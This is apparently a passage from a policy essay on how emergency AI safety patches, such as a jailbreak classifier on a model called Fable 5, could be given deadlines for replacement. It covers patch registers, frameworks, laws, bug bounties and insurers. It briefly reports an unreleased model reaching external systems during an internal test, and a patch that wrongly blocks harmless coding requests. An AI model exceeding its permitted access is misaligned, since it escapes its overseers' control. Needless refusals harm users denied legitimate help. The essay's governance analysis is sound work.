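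In the successful cases, somebody also knew how to make the repair, which no rule can ensure. Airlines could order the part, agencies could download the update, and the companies that heard from Project Zero could nearly always correct their own code within weeks. Premise 4 is therefore fairly strong for patches such as Fable 5's first biology classifier. A patch for a jailbreak with no known fix would more likely follow the pattern of the national emergencies, and a developer allowed to approve its own renewals would probably keep approving them.

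## Who could hold an AI developer to a deadline

To hold a developer to an expiry date, someone has to know that the patch exists, be able to judge whether its replacement works, and be able to penalize delay. At sea, a surveyor does the first two, and insurers and port inspectors impose most of the penalties. For AI, the candidates for these roles are the developer itself, outside researchers, governments, insurers and large customers.

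### A register of patches

Only the developer can be expected to know about all of its patches, so any scheme has to start with a register kept by the developer. The example below shows what an entry might look like for the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic has published no such entry. The first four rows use facts from its announcements, the review date follows the invented timetable for the lowest severity level, and the remaining rows are suggestions.

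| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | A way of prompting the model into identifying exploitable software flaws |
| Patch | New safety classifier, in use from 1 July 2026 |
| Evidence at release | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| Known harm | Flags more harmless coding requests; number unpublished |
| Next decision | 31 July 2026 |
| Owner | A named engineer, with a successor named before that person leaves the team |
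| Approver | Someone outside the safeguards team with no launch riding on the answer |
| Closed by | A passed removal test, or the normal release tests |

The entry needs an owner so that somebody is still responsible for the patch after its author has moved on to the next model.

Finding an independent approver is harder. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its safety policy but also approves the release of new models, and could end up reviewing a patch that had made one of those releases possible. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse those decisions, so someone who reported to the board would be a better choice.

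### What the safety frameworks require

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit the most serious risks from their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained something close to a rule on jury rigs. It required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place immediately, its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on one subject to a less capable model. They had to share the plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If interim measures weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw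 the model until the full safeguards were ready.

This clause provided for a temporary repair, a standard for the permanent one and a penalty for failure, but it set no deadline for the permanent repair. The interim measures could stay in place until the full safeguards were ready. Because they had to give the same level of assurance as the full safeguards, there was little safety reason to hurry. Oddly, the full safeguards did have a deadline, because Anthropic had to re-approve them at least once a year.

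Anthropic dropped the clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, from July, it says it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must discuss noteworthy cases where its safeguards departed from the previous report's description, even temporarily. The company also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" changes don't significantly increase risk. The policy doesn't define when a temporary change becomes an ongoing one, which an expiry date would settle.

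The new policy provides for more outside checking. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company must also review a Risk Report if it covers models above a high capability threshold and Anthropic has cut important material from the public version. These experts could probably judge a patch, but only if Anthropic told them about it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, praises the reports for their transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

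Anthropic's plans for handling jailbreaks don't require a second repair either. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a rapid response, often possible in one to ten days, in which staff adjust the classifiers, and a long-term response, which takes weeks to months and may involve entirely new defences. The choice depends on how widely known and how powerful the jailbreak is, what each response would require, and how much it would disrupt legitimate users. The report treats the two as responses to different attacks rather than as successive steps. A plan from October 2024 also lets staff adjust the model's prompting until a jailbreak patch is ready.

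Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy describes that plan and also records a deadline the company missed. The first version of the policy required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and one round of tests finished three days late. Anthropic disclosed this and changed the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality testing. The change may well have been right, but a company that sets its own deadline can always find a reason to extend it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that reason is sound or just convenient.

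The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers safeguards that stop working but not safeguards that are meant to be temporary. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient, but the framework sets no time limit for doing so. The framework's list of possible ways to measure how well safeguards work includes the time taken to patch a newly known jailbreak, but not the time taken to replace the patch. A company could therefore do well on this measure just by adding stopgaps quickly.

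OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training, after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test. A developer can therefore seriously set back its own work. But pausing training takes nothing away from existing customers, so it is probably an easier decision than withdrawing a product.

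The general risk process in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) includes detecting, mitigating and reporting incidents but does not distinguish temporary fixes from lasting ones. The company may wait until a model has reached a dangerous level of ability before deciding which safeguards the model needs. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin" and finds that the framework relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

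These gaps are typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many of the promises were too vague to check whether a company had kept them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail.

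The companies could score much higher by copying one another. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest for governance because companies can borrow those practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still in development. A patch register with an independent approver is a governance measure, so developers could introduce one without a research breakthrough.

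The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's current version. Even so, none of the three companies' rules on interim measures would have set a review date for Fable 5's July classifier.

### Researchers who find the holes

Outside researchers can't see a patch, but they can often detect one when a jailbreak that worked yesterday fails today. Good researchers are also well placed to judge the replacement by trying to break it. But they have few ways to penalize a developer for delay. The main one is publicity, and many developers' disclosure rules either restrict it or give researchers no safe way to use it.

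Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google pointed users to the feedback buttons in its products, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that had produced it. Researchers also take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' usage rules and the usual protections for security research may not apply.

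OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. But researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing any jailbreak found in the programme, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. A researcher who discovered that a two-year-old stopgap was still the only defence against a jailbreak could therefore tell only Anthropic. It is also unclear whether these agreements let a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

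Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic launched this programme after the US government had forced Fable 5 off the market. If they are right, other developers may need similar pressure.

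One proposal is for an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and relevant government bodies, and publish how long each fix took. It would be based on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond.

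A clearinghouse that recorded only the time to the first fix would have the same problem as OpenAI's measure, because it would stop counting when the emergency patch went in. It would also need to record the date of the replacement. Before closing the case, it could ask whoever found the fault to attack the replacement. This would be an easy way to have it tested by someone who already knows the fault and has good reason to want to find it again.

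### What the laws require after an incident

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the state has amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

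| Rule | What the developer must do after an incident | Date for replacing an interim fix |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; send updates at least every four weeks until it is resolved; send a final report within 60 days after that | None |
| California, SB 53 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report within 72 hours | None |

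All these time limits apply to reports. The EU code comes closest to setting a review date, since it requires a developer to report every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved. But an emergency patch that stops the harm may well be enough for the developer to call the incident resolved and stop reporting.

Most jailbreaks would never lead to an incident report, because the EU definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. California's mostly does too. A researcher who gets a model to describe a nerve agent and then reports it responsibly has caused no such harm, so the patch that follows would not normally appear in an incident report.

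Regulators could still enforce a deadline under both laws already in force. The European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers a commitment during talks with the Commission, such as replacing a patch by March, the Commission can make it binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A binding commitment would be very like a condition of class, although the Commission would need evidence of a serious risk at EU level before it could start the process.

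In California, a developer can be fined up to a million dollars for violating its own framework. If a company wrote expiry dates for patches into that document, the state's attorney general could presumably enforce them. But a company can be punished only for breaking promises it has made, which gives it a strong reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A phrase such as "as appropriate" would make a violation very hard to prove.

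Developers are adapting their documents to these laws. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's section on critical safety incidents covers triage, investigation, mitigation and external reporting. A date for the second repair would fit there if a regulator asked for one.

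At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order mostly covers the period before a launch, whereas emergency patches come afterwards. It also set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which Anthropic has promised to join. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. It is therefore unclear whether participants have agreed to any follow-up on patches, but no public rule sets a date for it.

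### The Fable 5 order as enforcement

The Commerce Department's export-control order of June 2026 is the only known case of a government forcing a leading developer to patch a jailbreak. The order cost Anthropic all public sales of its best model, and the company had a new classifier ready within weeks.

But Commerce had published no standard that the safeguards had to meet. Anthropic complained afterwards that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and they had none for when to stop either. A surveyor, by contrast, has to put the damage and the due date in writing, so that the owner knows what will clear the condition. According to CNAS, the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic said the evidence against it was only verbal. The two sides still disagreed about how serious the fault was two weeks into the suspension,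 when CNAS was writing.

The order also restricted the wrong thing. It barred foreigners from using the model for any purpose, but the fault concerned one kind of request, no matter who made it. A narrower order might have suspended only the model's help with finding software flaws.

Government pressure may also have made the patch worse. A developer that must satisfy officials worried about hacking has a strong incentive to block too much, because false positives don't affect the officials. The new classifier did flag more harmless coding requests. The government then lifted the controls with no published requirement that Anthropic narrow the classifier later. In maritime terms, the ship returned to service on a temporary repair without a condition of class. That would have been the ideal moment to set a deadline, since Anthropic would have agreed to almost any reasonable date to get Fable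 5 back on sale.

CNAS proposes a standing process in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks. The two agencies would reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, assess the severity and choose a proportionate response. An agency that had done this would have most of what it needed for a removal test. It could keep the attacks and rerun them when the developer said the replacement was ready.

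Anthropic has already agreed to part of this. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can have them independently tested. That would let the government evaluate at least one company's patches. However, these promises are voluntary and concern only the first fix. The government also still has informal power over developers. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Fear of the government's response can make a developer act quickly, but if the conditions for a licence are unpublished, the developer can't know what work it has to finish.

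### Insurers and large customers

Much of the enforcement at sea comes from the threat of losing insurance, but AI developers have less cover to lose. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. An insurer that has excluded this risk has no reason to inspect it and cannot threaten to withdraw cover for it.

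In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a specialist policy through Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than when the insurer first assessed them. An insurer like that has to test the tool and keep the results, so it could notice if a patch made a chatbot refuse too much. But it insures the business that uses the tool, not the developer that wrote the patch. There seems to be no public example of a policy that requires a developer to replace an emergency patch by a fixed date.

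Contracts with large customers are mostly confidential, and none is publicly known to include such a duty either. Anthropic's 2025 policy had the developer check the customer instead. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer had to check major deployment partnerships for consistency with the policy, and the company had to document that its models would meet the ASL-3 standard on a partner's systems.

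A big cloud company could hold an AI developer to a deadline. Amazon sells access to Claude, and its researchers were skilled enough to find the jailbreak that led to the June order. It could ask for notice of any patch that affects its customers, a date for reviewing the patch, and a lower price if the review doesn't happen by then. It would probably care more about false positives, which make the product worse for its own customers, than about a jailbreak that harms strangers. Governments have the opposite bias. A reviewer who heard from both would get a fairer view of a patch than either could give alone.

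### If competitors don't withdraw their models

Withdrawing a model when a deadline passes may send its users to a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses this argument to explain why the company no longer promises to meet its strictest safety recommendations on its own. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

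The other two companies also take competitors into account. Google DeepMind may count weak safeguards on similar models as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than that competitor. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards slip over time.

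Competition is a strong argument against a duty that only one company accepts, but a much weaker one against a law that binds them all. Anthropic wants rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". The penalty can also be milder than withdrawal, such as narrowing access, which affected 1.5% of sessions in the earlier worked example. A developer could survive that even if its competitors did nothing, and some would accept it to satisfy a regulator or a large customer.

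### If attackers can read the register

A public list of unrepaired faults would help attackers, especially if it explained the faults in detail. Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports show one way to handle this. The company may remove details that could help someone cause harm, but it must disclose that it made each cut, and it tries to give a brief reason. If there is an outside review, the reviewers see nearly everything and say publicly whether they think the cuts were justified.

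A patch register could work the same way. It would publish only dates, severity levels and renewals, and an outside tester would check that the rest needed to stay secret. Some risk would remain, because more people would know the secret. But the person who found the jailbreak already knows it, and others who never reported it may too, so the developer gains little by hiding it from an inspector.

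### If anyone can download the model

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has released for anyone to download. The Commission's power to order a recall would reach the developer's own service and perhaps the large companies that host the model, but not the copies on private machines. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that a model might be unable to pass the company's jailbreak tests if the company released the weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards by further training.

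Open models also limit what enforcement against closed ones can achieve. When Anthropic tested the exploit from the Amazon report on other models, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese model family with downloadable weights, could produce it too. Taking Fable 5 offline therefore did not remove access to that ability.

One reply is to move the deadline to before the release. A developer that can't repair a model later should have to test it more thoroughly first, including with its safeguards trained away. After release, an expiry rule could still apply to companies that run open models for paying customers, since they can add and replace filters as the developer of a closed model can. If a capable open model can already do what a patch on a closed model prevents, the reviewer has a reason to lower the jailbreak's severity level.
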